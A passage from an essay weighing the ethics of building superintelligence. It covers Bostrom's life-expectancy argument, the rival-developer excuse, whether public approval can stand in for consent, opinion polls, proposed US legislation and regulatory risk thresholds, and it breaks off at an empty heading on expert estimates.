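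Even limited concern for later generations changes the results a great deal. One commenter supposed that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come later. In the example with a 50% starting risk that falls by 5% a year, they could then wait almost 22 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would be about 16% instead of 32%.

Bostrom thinks that counting only existing people may be part of a more plausible view, and so is worth studying separately. He told his critics that he wouldn't argue that it is the correct view, or the one he holds after weighing everything. He had planned a second analysis including future generations, but left it out because the paper was already long. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they counted all possible future people equally, since they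 borrow heavily to fund current spending. His critics answered that governments do plan for nuclear waste and climate change decades or centuries ahead. Both observations are consistent with people caring about future generations, though much less than about themselves.

Häggström is not satisfied with the explanation that the paper only works out the consequences of one view. He thinks this restriction lets Bostrom deny that he is recommending anything, while policymakers may take the conclusions as advice. In the discussion, Bostrom admitted that people might quote him carelessly, but said that working out what follows from a well-known position is normal and healthy in philosophy. His own wording makes careless quotation more likely, because the paper opens with the unqualified claim that developing superintelligence is like risky surgery, and readers learn only afterwards whose interests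 the comparison leaves out.

### Killing 97% so that 3% live longer

According to a footnote in the paper, the probability of disaster can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die at launch. One commenter explained what this implies. Suppose a machine would certainly kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and give each of the others 1,400 more years. Each person's expected remaining life would be 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, slightly more than the 40 expected without the machine. The simple model therefore ranks using this machine above doing nothing, just as it does a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Yet most people would be horrified by a plan to kill 7.76 billion people so that 240 million could live much longer.

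The commenter then argued that anyone who cares even a little about future generations should think Bostrom's gamble worse than the massacre, because the massacre's survivors could have children and carry on what people value, while the gamble would probably leave nobody to do so. The same comparison gives a smaller number for the more complicated models, where launching at a 32% risk would correspond to killing about two and a half billion people for the benefit of the rest.

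Bostrom replied that he never meant the simple model to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, only that a launch at that risk would raise life expectancy under the model's assumptions. He also gave two reasons for judging the massacre differently from the launch. First, killing people may be worse than allowing technological progress to continue, even if the numbers are the same. Second, the massacre would leave some people dead and others with 1,400 years of life, and people may object to that inequality even though everyone had the same chance beforehand.

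The point about inequality is fair, and an ex post contractualist could make it too. But it counts the absence of inequality after a failed launch in the gamble's favour, which is odd because there would be no inequality only because everyone would be dead. The point about killing works less well for a company than for a bystander. A company that builds and switches on a system is doing more than allowing progress to continue. Unlike the people running the massacre, it wouldn't intend anyone to die, but it would know that its own act might kill everyone.

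### Whether delay wrongs the sick

Amodei writes in his September essay that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. If superintelligence could cure most diseases, a long delay would put many more families in that position, and they might feel wronged by the people responsible.

Whether they would be right depends partly on the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, which also separated the mining company from the charity in the asteroid example. A factory that releases a carcinogen harms the people who get cancer from it. A scientist who retires a year before she would have found the cure does not harm them, although they would have lived if she had kept working. A company that launches a lethal AI system is like the factory, and a company that decides not to build one is more like the scientist. If this distinction matters morally, the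 sick have a weaker complaint against a company that stops than everyone has against a company that goes ahead.

A government that bans advanced AI is in a different position, because it forcibly stops other people from helping. A gunman who keeps a surgeon away from a bleeding patient has done much more than fail to help. One defender of rapid progress made this comparison in the discussion of Bostrom's paper, and it is a good answer to the claim that a ban merely lets disease take its course.

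But suppose the surgeon's only way to save the patient releases a gas that has a one in twenty chance of killing everyone in the hospital. A guard who stopped her would not wrong the patient, whose claim to treatment doesn't extend to treatment that puts hundreds of others in such danger. If the chance were one in a billion, the guard would seriously wrong the patient by stopping her. So a ban wrongs the sick only if the launch it prevents would have been permissible, and their complaint alone can't show that it would have been.

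Utilitarians give the distinction no weight of its own and would compare the deaths directly. If superintelligence ended all ordinary deaths on the day of its launch, a one-year delay would mean about 62 million more deaths, or 0.8% of the people now alive. Counting only people now alive, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by roughly 0.8 percentage points or more. If the risk falls each year by a twentieth of its current level, waiting another year is worthwhile when the risk is 50%, because it falls by 2.5 points, but not when the risk is 10%, because it falls by only half a point. The delay would probably lead to fewer extra deaths than this estimate, since new treatments would take time to reach everyone.

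Even under a justified ban, some people would die who might otherwise have lived. A government that imposed one would have a strong reason to spend more on ordinary medical research and on AI tools too limited to threaten anyone. This spending would help some of the people harmed by the delay. By Bostrom's own reasoning, it would also make a longer delay acceptable.

### If a rival would build it anyway

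A developer might agree that superintelligence is too dangerous to build and still keep building it, because somebody less careful would otherwise build it first. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, illustrated this argument with hypothetical numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly, but only a 60% chance when another company does, then Anthropic stopping alone would lower everyone's chance of survival by 20 percentage points.

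In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends Anthropic on similar grounds. He argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully people build AI, so building it is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. By leading the industry, Anthropic hopes to show that careful methods work and to pressure competitors to copy them, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

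The argument from rivals works only if joining the race does not speed it up much. On the commenter's numbers, a good outcome is 80% likely if Anthropic finishes first and 60% likely if another company does, so if Anthropic has an even chance of finishing first, the overall chance is 70%. If the other companies would work more slowly without Anthropic behind them, and this raised their chance of a good outcome to 75%, everyone would be safer if Anthropic withdrew. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad bargain, because Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence while its own safety standards remain "woefully inadequate".

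"Someone else would do it" is normally a poor excuse. A hired killer can't defend himself by saying that his client would have found another killer. The excuse is better when taking part makes the victims safer. If a drunk man is about to drive a bus down a mountain road, a sober passenger may take the wheel without asking and can justify this to everyone on board. His case is weaker if a second bus speeds up to stay ahead of him. Each AI company that uses this argument sees itself as the sober passenger, so several companies can all accept the argument and end up in a race that none of them wanted.

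In late 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for other companies to slow down, Amodei announces in the passage that StanislavKrym quotes. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its makers intend) and the security protecting it from theft. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

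The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is less impressed by the delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports the group's estimate that the six weeks postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Other research at the company continues during that time. The group expects more from a rule that makes companies wait before they use a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days at first.

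| Measure | Estimated median effect |
|---|---|
| Delay one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| Wait 14 days before each new model helps with AI research | Full automation of AI research comes about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about 4 weeks later |
| Wait 60–90 days | Full automation of AI research comes about 2 months later, and automation of nearly all office work 3.5 to 5 months later |

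The estimates for the waiting periods are highly uncertain and assume that companies keep to the rule throughout the period of rapid progress. The estimates also measure only time, and six weeks of security work could make Anthropic's next model safer even if it arrived on almost the same date.

Bostrom's comparison gives a rough idea of how much safer a delay of two to three days would need to make superintelligence. If every cure also came two to three days later, and superintelligence would have ended all ordinary deaths, between 340,000 and 510,000 more people would die. To make up for these deaths, counting only people now alive, the delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by between one in 24,000 and one in 16,000. Anyone who puts the present risk at several per cent or more could easily believe that better security and alignment would achieve that, but would probably also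 think the delay far too short.

Lifland does think so. The group thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China, so a domestic slowdown can't be enough. It wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would start again only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

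According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026), Amodei wrote on 6 December that the United States should pause only as part of a global effort that included China. He called the chances of China joining "very low" but said "we should try". In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination, and why anyone assumes that the American government would still control a system powerful enough to provide it. If the winner can't control what it builds, people in both countries lose regardless of who finishes first, so each government has a selfish reason to want both countries to slow down. China may therefore be more willing to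 join a pause than Amodei expects, though perhaps only if one side is willing to pause first.

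## Whether public approval can stand in for each person's consent

If the United States and China agreed on a pause, or on terms for going ahead, two governments would be deciding for eight billion people, most of whom live in neither country. Many people who object to risks imposed without consent would still accept some form of public approval, since nobody can ask everyone individually. But it is hard to justify the risk to someone who voted no or never had a vote.

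### The veto problem

Suppose a company must get the consent of all 10,000 residents of a town before building a chemical plant nearby. If each resident is 99.9% likely to agree, independently of the others, the chance that all of them agree is 0.999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about one in 22,000. For a project that affects the whole world, there would be about eight refusals even if only one person in a billion refused. A rule requiring everyone's consent therefore forbids nearly every large project, much as an absolute right against risk would. It also lets any resident demand a fortune for a signature. But without the rule, some people have to live beside the plant against their will, and this dilemma is called the *veto problem*.

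Hansson has other reasons for not applying medical informed consent to engineering. A surgeon knows who her patient is, but nobody can list everyone a chemical plant might affect. Patients also usually accept or refuse a treatment that someone else has worked out, whereas residents may want a say in where the plant goes or whether the town needs one. The first problem disappears when the risk is extinction, because everyone alive is affected. The second gets worse, because a yes-or-no question about superintelligence leaves out slower and more limited ways of developing AI.

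Häggström thinks the closest comparison with advanced AI is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming. One method is to spray sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, cites the Oxford Principles, guidelines under which researchers should notify and consult the people affected and "ideally" obtain their informed consent. Informed consent looks impossible for the sulphate method because some of the people affected are not born yet, nobody could opt out, and scientists are too unsure of the effects to inform anyone fully.

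Wong separates consent's role in making a decision legitimate, meaning that whoever made it had the authority to do so, from its role in justifying the danger to a particular person. If a fairly elected council holds open hearings and then votes to put the plant next to one family's house, it has the authority to decide. But it still owes the family a reason for endangering them rather than somebody else, and the size of the majority is not such a reason. So public approval might be a good basis for the council's authority but a poor justification for endangering that family.

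### Agreeing by using the product

A patient who silently accepts an injection tacitly consents to it, because she knows what is about to happen, could easily object, and would not get the injection if she did. Using ChatGPT does not meet these conditions for consenting to what AI companies are doing, though some people conclude that the public has consented because ChatGPT had 100 million active users two months after its launch.

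A woman who asks a chatbot for a shopping list may have accepted the risk of a bad list, but she has not agreed to the development of a system that might kill her, and she may not know that the company behind the chatbot is working on one. Objecting can also put her at a disadvantage if her employer expects her to use AI or her competitors already do. According to Data & Society's *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, there is almost no meaningful way to opt out of unregulated apps and digital services, and most people do not read the terms before using them.

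Someone who managed to avoid every AI product would face the same risk of extinction as the most enthusiastic user. David Hume made a similar point in 1748 about the claim that people consent to their government by staying in the country. He wrote that one might as well say a man carried aboard a ship while asleep consents to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. People who object to superintelligence have even less choice than that man, because they have no way to leave.

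The number of users shows that many people find AI useful, which matters when adding up its benefits. But a person who pays $20 a month for a chatbot shows only that it is worth that much to her, not what risk her neighbours would accept.

### What people would agree to if someone asked

Hypothetical consent justifies treating an unconscious patient because nobody can ask her and nearly everyone in her position wants to live. Most adults can answer questions about AI, and their answers would differ. A surgeon who operates on a conscious patient without asking her wrongs her, even if he correctly believes she would agree.

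The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave an example of how little a hypothetical agreement binds anyone. On Monday a man does not know what his painting is worth and would have sold it for $100 if someone had offered. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. The fact that he would have agreed on Monday does not make it fair to force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

A company might appeal instead to what people would say if they were fully informed and rational. The answer then depends on what the company assumes people care about. If superintelligence would give them 1,400 more years of life, people who care only about how long they live would accept Bostrom's 97% risk, but people who also care whether their grandchildren have children would refuse. This kind of imagined consent only restates the claim that the gamble would be good for people, and the company would do better to argue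 for that claim directly.

People who don't exist yet are even harder to consult, or to imagine consulting. In *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, Gunderson (2008) argues that the debate about whether future generations would consent to inherited genetic changes is so confused that informed consent provides no reason to restrict the technology. The same presumably applies to superintelligence, but then a company could not claim that future generations would have approved of it either. Future people may still have a claim to protection, as the child in the man-trap case does.

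Some philosophers would sometimes override even an actual refusal. In *Earned Consent*, Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue that consent to solar geoengineering is not absolute, given the worsening climate and the slow response to it. This is easiest to accept when a country that has burned coal for a century refuses a measure that would protect poorer countries from the heat, because it would be leaving others exposed to a danger it helped cause. One could similarly argue that healthy people may not refuse superintelligence while others die of diseases it could cure. But the healthy did not cause those diseases, and few people think that a stranger's illness obliges them to accept a serious risk of death.

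### Putting it to a vote

Häggström demands democratic consent partly because he expects the companies' plans, even if they succeed, to disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society, and he thinks it unjust to do that to people without their agreement. This reason does not depend on the risk of extinction. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it, and in August 2025 he saw neither condition met.

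It isn't obvious why a vote should replace consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Plato's argument that people who need governing should go to someone able to govern, just as a sick man goes to a physician. A common reply is the Condorcet jury theorem. If a question has a right answer and each voter independently has a 51% chance of finding it, a majority of 1,001 voters will be right about 74% of the time, and a majority of 10,001 about 98% of the time. With a million voters, a mistake is practically impossible.

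Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority is less reliable than a single voter if each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If 1,001 voters each have a 49% chance of being right, the majority is right only 26% of the time. The theorem also assumes that voters judge independently, which they don't if they all watch the same misleading advertisements. Even when its assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that the majority is likely to be right, whereas a patient's refusal counts even when she is mistaken.

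A better defence of relying on public approval is that when people have to share one decision, a vote gives each of them an equal part in it. Nobody then lives under the arbitrary control of a few executives, and on the non-domination account, consent matters because it protects people from such control. This defence works only if people also have some control over the question they vote on.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
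|---|---|---|---|
| A | Build soon | Build after a long delay | Never build |
| B | Build after a long delay | Never build | Build soon |
| C | Never build | Build soon | Build after a long delay |

Group C would rather not have superintelligence, but if it is coming, they want it early enough to benefit from the cures. Voters therefore prefer building soon to waiting, waiting to never building, and never building to building soon, each by two to one. Whichever option wins, two-thirds of voters would have preferred another one, so the people who write the ballot paper can choose the result by choosing which two options to offer. This is a practical reason to share Hansson's objection to asking people only to accept or reject a finished plan.

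### Who belongs to the deciding public

Political theorists often appeal to the *all-affected principle*, which holds that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. They can dispute where the area affected by a chemical plant ends, but a system that might kill everyone affects everyone. The principle therefore implies that everyone should have a say in whether to build it, which no existing institution can arrange.

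American voters could put pressure on most of the leading companies, but the United States has only about 4% of the world's population. In the United Nations General Assembly, every state has one vote, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, counts for as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Weighting the votes by population would be fairer to Indians, but it would give many votes to governments that do not hold free elections. The Chinese government's approval of a project, for example, would be weak evidence of what most Chinese people wanted. Even a worldwide referendum would leave out children, who are roughly three in ten people alive and have the most years to lose.

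The timing of the decision also matters. Wong describes an argument that the public should have a say before geoengineering research begins, because vested interests and "institutional momentum" will push the research towards deployment. AI companies have already spent enormous sums, and their investors expect a return. A vote just before launch would take place when the pressure to approve was greatest, and possibly after the system had become dangerous inside the company.

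### Whether a majority may risk a minority's lives

Imagine an island with 100 people, 60 of whom have a disease that will soon kill them. An experiment has a 95% chance of curing them and a 5% chance of releasing a gas that kills everyone on the island. All 60 patients vote for the experiment and all 40 healthy people vote against it.

People who believe in a right against risk would count 60 consents and 40 refusals. A patient can waive only her own right, so the vote changes nothing for the other 40. An ex ante contractualist would compare a patient's complaint with a healthy person's, and would reach the same verdict if there were one patient and 99 healthy people. A utilitarian would approve the experiment because it cuts expected deaths from 60 to five, and would do so even if the vote had gone the other way.

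So none of these theories treats the vote itself as decisive. To do that, one must believe that a fair procedure has its own authority when people disagree and have to act together. That is plausible for most laws. A parliament that raises the speed limit knows that some people will die as a result, and the citizens who voted against it usually accept the outcome. They benefit from other laws they supported and can campaign to lower the limit again after the next election.

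A minority that lost a vote on superintelligence might never have another election in which to reverse the result, which is a strong reason to treat it differently from a vote on a speed limit. But the majority would share the danger. A city that votes to put its toxic waste in a distant village risks only the villagers, whereas people who vote for a risk of extinction also risk themselves and their children. That should make them more careful, although an 85-year-old in poor health has less to lose than a teenager.

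A higher threshold would reduce the problem without removing it. If everyone alive could vote and two-thirds had to agree, up to 2.7 billion people could still be overruled. At 99%, up to 80 million could be. Raising the threshold also makes it easier for a small group to block a cure that nearly everyone wants.

### The demand for public buy-in

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement's signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that people can develop it safely and controllably. Developers would therefore have to wait for public support even if every expert considered their system safe.

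The philosopher Émile Torres puts the demand much more angrily in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, published in September 2026. Torres complains that OpenAI and Anthropic promise a flourishing democracy once superintelligence arrives but never asked anyone whether to build it. In 2016 Altman said OpenAI planned to let large parts of the world elect representatives to a new governance board. He added that if he weren't involved, he would wonder why these people got to decide what happened to him. According to Torres, OpenAI never set up anything of the kind.

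Torres calls this tyranny, and asks what would happen if the head of McDonald's announced a 25% chance that everyone who ate its burgers in the coming year would die. The comparison understates the objection to the AI companies in one respect, because McDonald's customers could avoid the risk by eating somewhere else.

Torres also thinks voters would probably end the effort to build transformative AI, though the evidence for this is weaker. The essay cites a survey by the jobs website Glassdoor in which the share of American employees with a favourable view of AI fell from 81% in 2019 to 43%. But people's opinions of today's AI may not predict how they would vote on superintelligence. Someone who hates their company's chatbot might still vote for a system that could cure their daughter.

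The complaint soon came from inside the industry too. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation. In posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight, he wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives", according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He mainly accused them of putting winning the race ahead of safety. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports his view that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

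Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believes Anthropic is trying its best but said it does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A company in that position cannot easily argue that the public needs no veto because experts have the risk under control. Its usual answer is the argument from rivals, which gives a reason to go ahead without permission but does not show that anyone consented.

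Critics of the demand for consent can fairly object that the Statement on Superintelligence does not define strong buy-in or say who would measure it and in which countries. A government could declare the condition met after a favourable opinion poll, and an opponent could always insist that support was still too weak. Companies might also manufacture approval through advertising or highly persuasive AI systems. These gaps would be serious in a law, but they are less serious in a short public statement, whose signatories could agree on the principle without agreeing on a procedure.

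Another answer is that elected governments already speak for the public. If Americans wanted a ban, they could vote for candidates who promised one. Democracies decide on most dangers this way, and a separate consent procedure for AI might let a well-organised campaign overrule a parliament. But an election combines hundreds of issues, so a voter who chooses a candidate because of housing policy has not approved that candidate's policy on superintelligence, and the candidate may not have one. An American election also does not authorise anyone to risk the lives of people in other countries.

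Other critics distrust any talk of superintelligence. In Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan argues that such talk turns immediate questions, such as corporate accountability and job losses, into abstract puzzles, and that the people who predict superintelligence most loudly are the ones building the systems. A campaign for a vote on superintelligence could distract the public from the AI that companies already sell. But it need not, because a public that won a say over superintelligence would probably find it easier to demand one over current AI.

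### What pollsters have found

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey that the institute published three days before the statement. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports the magazine's own poll. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an academic survey from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, funded by the university's research foundation, the John Templeton Foundation and the Morgridge Institute.

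| Pollster | Who answered, and when | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | 64% want no superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or want none ever; 5% want it as quickly as possible |
| Eom and colleagues | 2,519 US adults, 7 to 16 October 2025 | 27% agree that it is wrong to create AI regardless of the benefits and 50% disagree; 36% agree that, given the benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create it |
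| The Argument | 3,008 registered US voters, 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 27% think it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI; 6% name AI as one of their two most important issues |

The first two surveys took place within days of each other, but their results seem very different. Much of the difference comes from how the questions described AI. The Future of Life Institute first gave people short definitions of expert-level and superhuman AI, while Eom and colleagues described AI in general, with examples including self-driving cars and music recommendations. So most Americans can reject the rapid development of superhuman AI while few of them think it wrong to create AI at all. Torres would need the same voters to oppose both the rapid development of superhuman AI and the creation of any AI.

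The 64% also combines people who want to wait with people who want superhuman AI never to exist. The institute separates these groups only for expert-level AI, which 40% would halt until it is proven safe and controllable and 17% would ban permanently. If opinion on superhuman AI is at all similar, many of those who object would accept it under certain conditions. The institute campaigns for such conditions, so it would be useful for other pollsters to repeat the question. Still, only 5% favour full speed, and different wording would be unlikely to turn that into a majority.

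Some people's fears about AI have little effect on their votes. In The Argument's polling, 27% of respondents expect extinction, but only about 2% of respondents both expect it and rank AI among their two most important issues. Those who left it out may not really believe what they told the pollster, or may think politicians can do nothing about it. Lakshya Jain, who runs the magazine's polling, thinks the danger feels theoretical and that opinion could change quickly once people felt the effects in their own lives. If so, public approval measured this year might be gone by the next.

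Many survey respondents do not seem to want the public to decide. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine the course of advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first and national government agencies a close second. People in the Wisconsin survey thought science should take up 57% of the public debate on AI policy and values 42%. Someone can reasonably hand a decision about her own safety to experts she trusts, as patients often do, but she can't do so on behalf of a neighbour who trusts nobody.

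None of these poll answers amounts to informed consent. A respondent has a few minutes to think and may never have heard of the risk before. She cannot stop the launch by answering "no", and she cannot withdraw a "yes" after it, whereas a patient can withdraw consent before an operation. A poll also measures how many people would agree, but each person gives consent only for herself. If a survey found that 90% of patients would accept an operation, a surgeon would still need consent from each patient.

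A citizens' assembly would deal with some of these faults. Organisers would pick a few hundred people at random, give them several weeks with experts from all sides, and let them propose their own options. Their conclusions would be far better informed than poll answers, and a government would have good reason to listen. But the members would still be speaking for billions of people who had not chosen them.

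### Bills in Congress and calls at the United Nations

Fortune reports that after Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Three other proposals were before Congress in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones.

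Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

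Under any of these proposals, elected politicians would give officials the power to refuse a release, a form of collective control that Americans do not have now. An approval would make a release lawful in the United States, but it would not show that Americans had agreed to a particular level of risk unless Congress had debated one and written it into the law. People in other countries would have had no part in the decision.

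Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. His call does not permit or forbid anyone to build anything. A resulting treaty could at least give Malawi's government a seat at the negotiations. The farmer there would then have a representative but still no veto, and his government might trade away his safety for cheaper access to the technology.

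## How much risk is acceptable, and whose attitude to risk should count

A law or treaty on advanced AI would have to specify how much risk is too much. Lawmakers might start from the risks people already tolerate, but people treat risks they choose very differently from risks others impose on them.

### Chosen and unchosen risks

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to use accident statistics to measure how much more risk people accept when they choose it themselves. He assumed that long experience had led society to a rough balance between the dangers and benefits of familiar technologies, so past death rates would show what people accept. He concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. By that ratio, people who would take up a sport with a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of death would accept only a one-in-a-million yearly chance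 from a nearby factory.

*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) retraces how Starr got this number. Starr estimated the risk and the monetary benefit of several activities, plotted one against the other, and drew separate curves for voluntary and involuntary activities. The curves lay about a factor of 1,000 apart. But the involuntary curve had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so the position of that point was arbitrary. Counting commercial aviation as involuntary is also odd, since most passengers buy their own tickets.

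When Otway and Cohen fitted new curves to the same data, leaving out natural hazards, the voluntary and involuntary curves crossed, so there was no single ratio between them. The data also depended heavily on how benefits were valued. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per American per year, but another reasonable method gave about $100. Otway and Cohen agreed that choice and control affect what people accept, but considered any numerical ratio speculative. Death rates also can't show whether people accepted a risk or didn't know about it.

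In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues directly asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands to judge 30 activities and technologies, from skiing to nuclear power. The respondents thought half of the risks should be lower, which casts doubt on Starr's assumption that people are content with the dangers they live with. They did accept somewhat more risk from things they considered more beneficial.

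In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the survey with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. Voluntariness had become more closely connected with dread, the gut-level fear of some dangers. But the risks people called involuntary were mostly the ones they also called uncontrollable, so it is hard to tell whether they minded having no choice or being unable to protect themselves.

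The participants rated skiing the most voluntary of the 30 activities and nuclear power the least. On average, they said skiing would have to be 7 to 12 times safer to be acceptable, and nuclear power about 2.5 times safer. Starr's ratio would suggest that nuclear power needed the larger improvement. The sample was small and averages like these are erratic, but they hardly support a fixed factor of 1,000.

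*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) lists other features of a risk that matter to people but are left out of death statistics, including how familiar it is, whether it threatens future generations, and whether the people in danger share fairly in the benefits. Superintelligence does badly on nearly all of them, so people can be alarmed about it without misjudging the probabilities. But not every such attitude is a good guide to policy, since a danger does not become more acceptable just because people have grown used to it.

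### What regulators allow

Some regulators have put numbers on acceptable risk. In its 1986 safety goals, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of sudden accidental death from other causes, which is roughly one in 2,000 a year. The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on aircraft systems limits the probability of failures that would normally destroy the aircraft. Britain's Health and Safety Executive set out limits on the risk to workers and the public in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

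| Regulator | Danger | Limit or target |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Sudden death of a neighbour in a reactor accident | About 1 in 2 million a year |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Severe damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 a year for each reactor |
| Federal Aviation Administration | Any one type of catastrophic system failure | About 1 in a billion per flight hour |
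| Health and Safety Executive | Death of a worker from the job | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Health and Safety Executive | Death of a member of the public from an industrial hazard | 1 in 10,000 a year |

The aviation figure is based on past accident rates. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, so they allowed one catastrophic system failure per 10 million flight hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind, so they allowed each one to occur once per billion flight hours.

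Someone who flies 50 hours a year would therefore face a yearly risk of about one in 200,000 from system failures, ten times the limit for the reactor's neighbour. The British limit for workers is also ten times the limit for the public. In both cases the person with more choice is allowed to face more danger, but the gap is much smaller than Starr's. Consent may not explain the whole gap, because workers are paid and regulators had practical reasons for the limits they chose.

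These limits concern accidents that leave nearly everyone alive. If everyone on Earth faced the neighbour's one-in-two-million risk from a single cause that would kill all of them or none, the expected loss would be 4,000 lives a year. Some regulators are stricter about large accidents than expected deaths alone would justify. Under a Dutch guideline for industrial sites, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times less likely. If the guideline were extended to eight billion deaths, it would allow a yearly probability of about 10<sup>−23</sup>, far below anything an engineer could verify.

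Some economists think that officials should not treat large accidents differently from small ones, because a policy that minimises expected deaths saves the most lives over time. In *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, Linnerooth-Bayer examines their complaint that governments overreact to rare and dramatic dangers and neglect everyday ones. The complaint is reasonable for chemical spills, where losses average out over many years and sites, but extinction can happen only once, so its losses would not average out.

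### A 2% limit and many releases

Scott Aaronson defines a person's *Faust parameter* as the highest probability of extinction they would accept for the sake of continued AI development, and he puts his own at 2%. The benefits of advanced AI might include protecting humanity from other threats. If people would otherwise face a 5% risk of extinction from war and engineered germs, and AI removed that risk while adding a 2% risk of its own, they would be safer overall.

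Häggström does not give his own figure for acceptable risk, but says it is far above 10<sup>−30</sup> and well below the present danger. He warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model. If OpenAI may take a 2% risk with one release, it may presumably do so with the next, and so may its competitors. If the risks are independent, humanity's chance of surviving *n* such releases is 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>.

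| Releases at 2% each | Chance that humanity survives them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 34 | 50.3% |
| 35 | 49.3% |
| 100 | 13% |

Companies could easily make 35 releases within a few years. To keep the total risk at 2%, they would have to limit the risk from each release to about one in 1,700.

The calculation assumes that the risk from each release is independent, which may be wrong. If the danger depends on a single unknown fact, such as whether a common training method produces hostile systems, many similar models could share one 2% risk. Surviving the first release would then be good evidence that the others are safe. But later models are more capable, so a method that was safe for the first ten could still fail on the eleventh.

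Aaronson could also say that he meant the 2% to cover AI development as a whole. That resolves the arithmetic problem, but someone would then have to divide the 2% among competing companies. If ten firms each used all of it, the combined risk would be 18%, even though each could truthfully say it had stayed within the limit.

People find it hard to see how small risks add up. Slovic and colleagues give the example of seat belts. A fatal crash happened only about once in 3.5 million trips, so wearing a belt on any one trip seemed hardly worth the trouble, but over 50 years of driving the chance of dying in a crash was about 1%. In a pilot study, people who considered the lifetime figure were more favourable to seat belts than people who considered a single trip. Similarly, an AI company that assesses only its next model leaves out the risk that accumulates over a series of models.

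### What experts estimate

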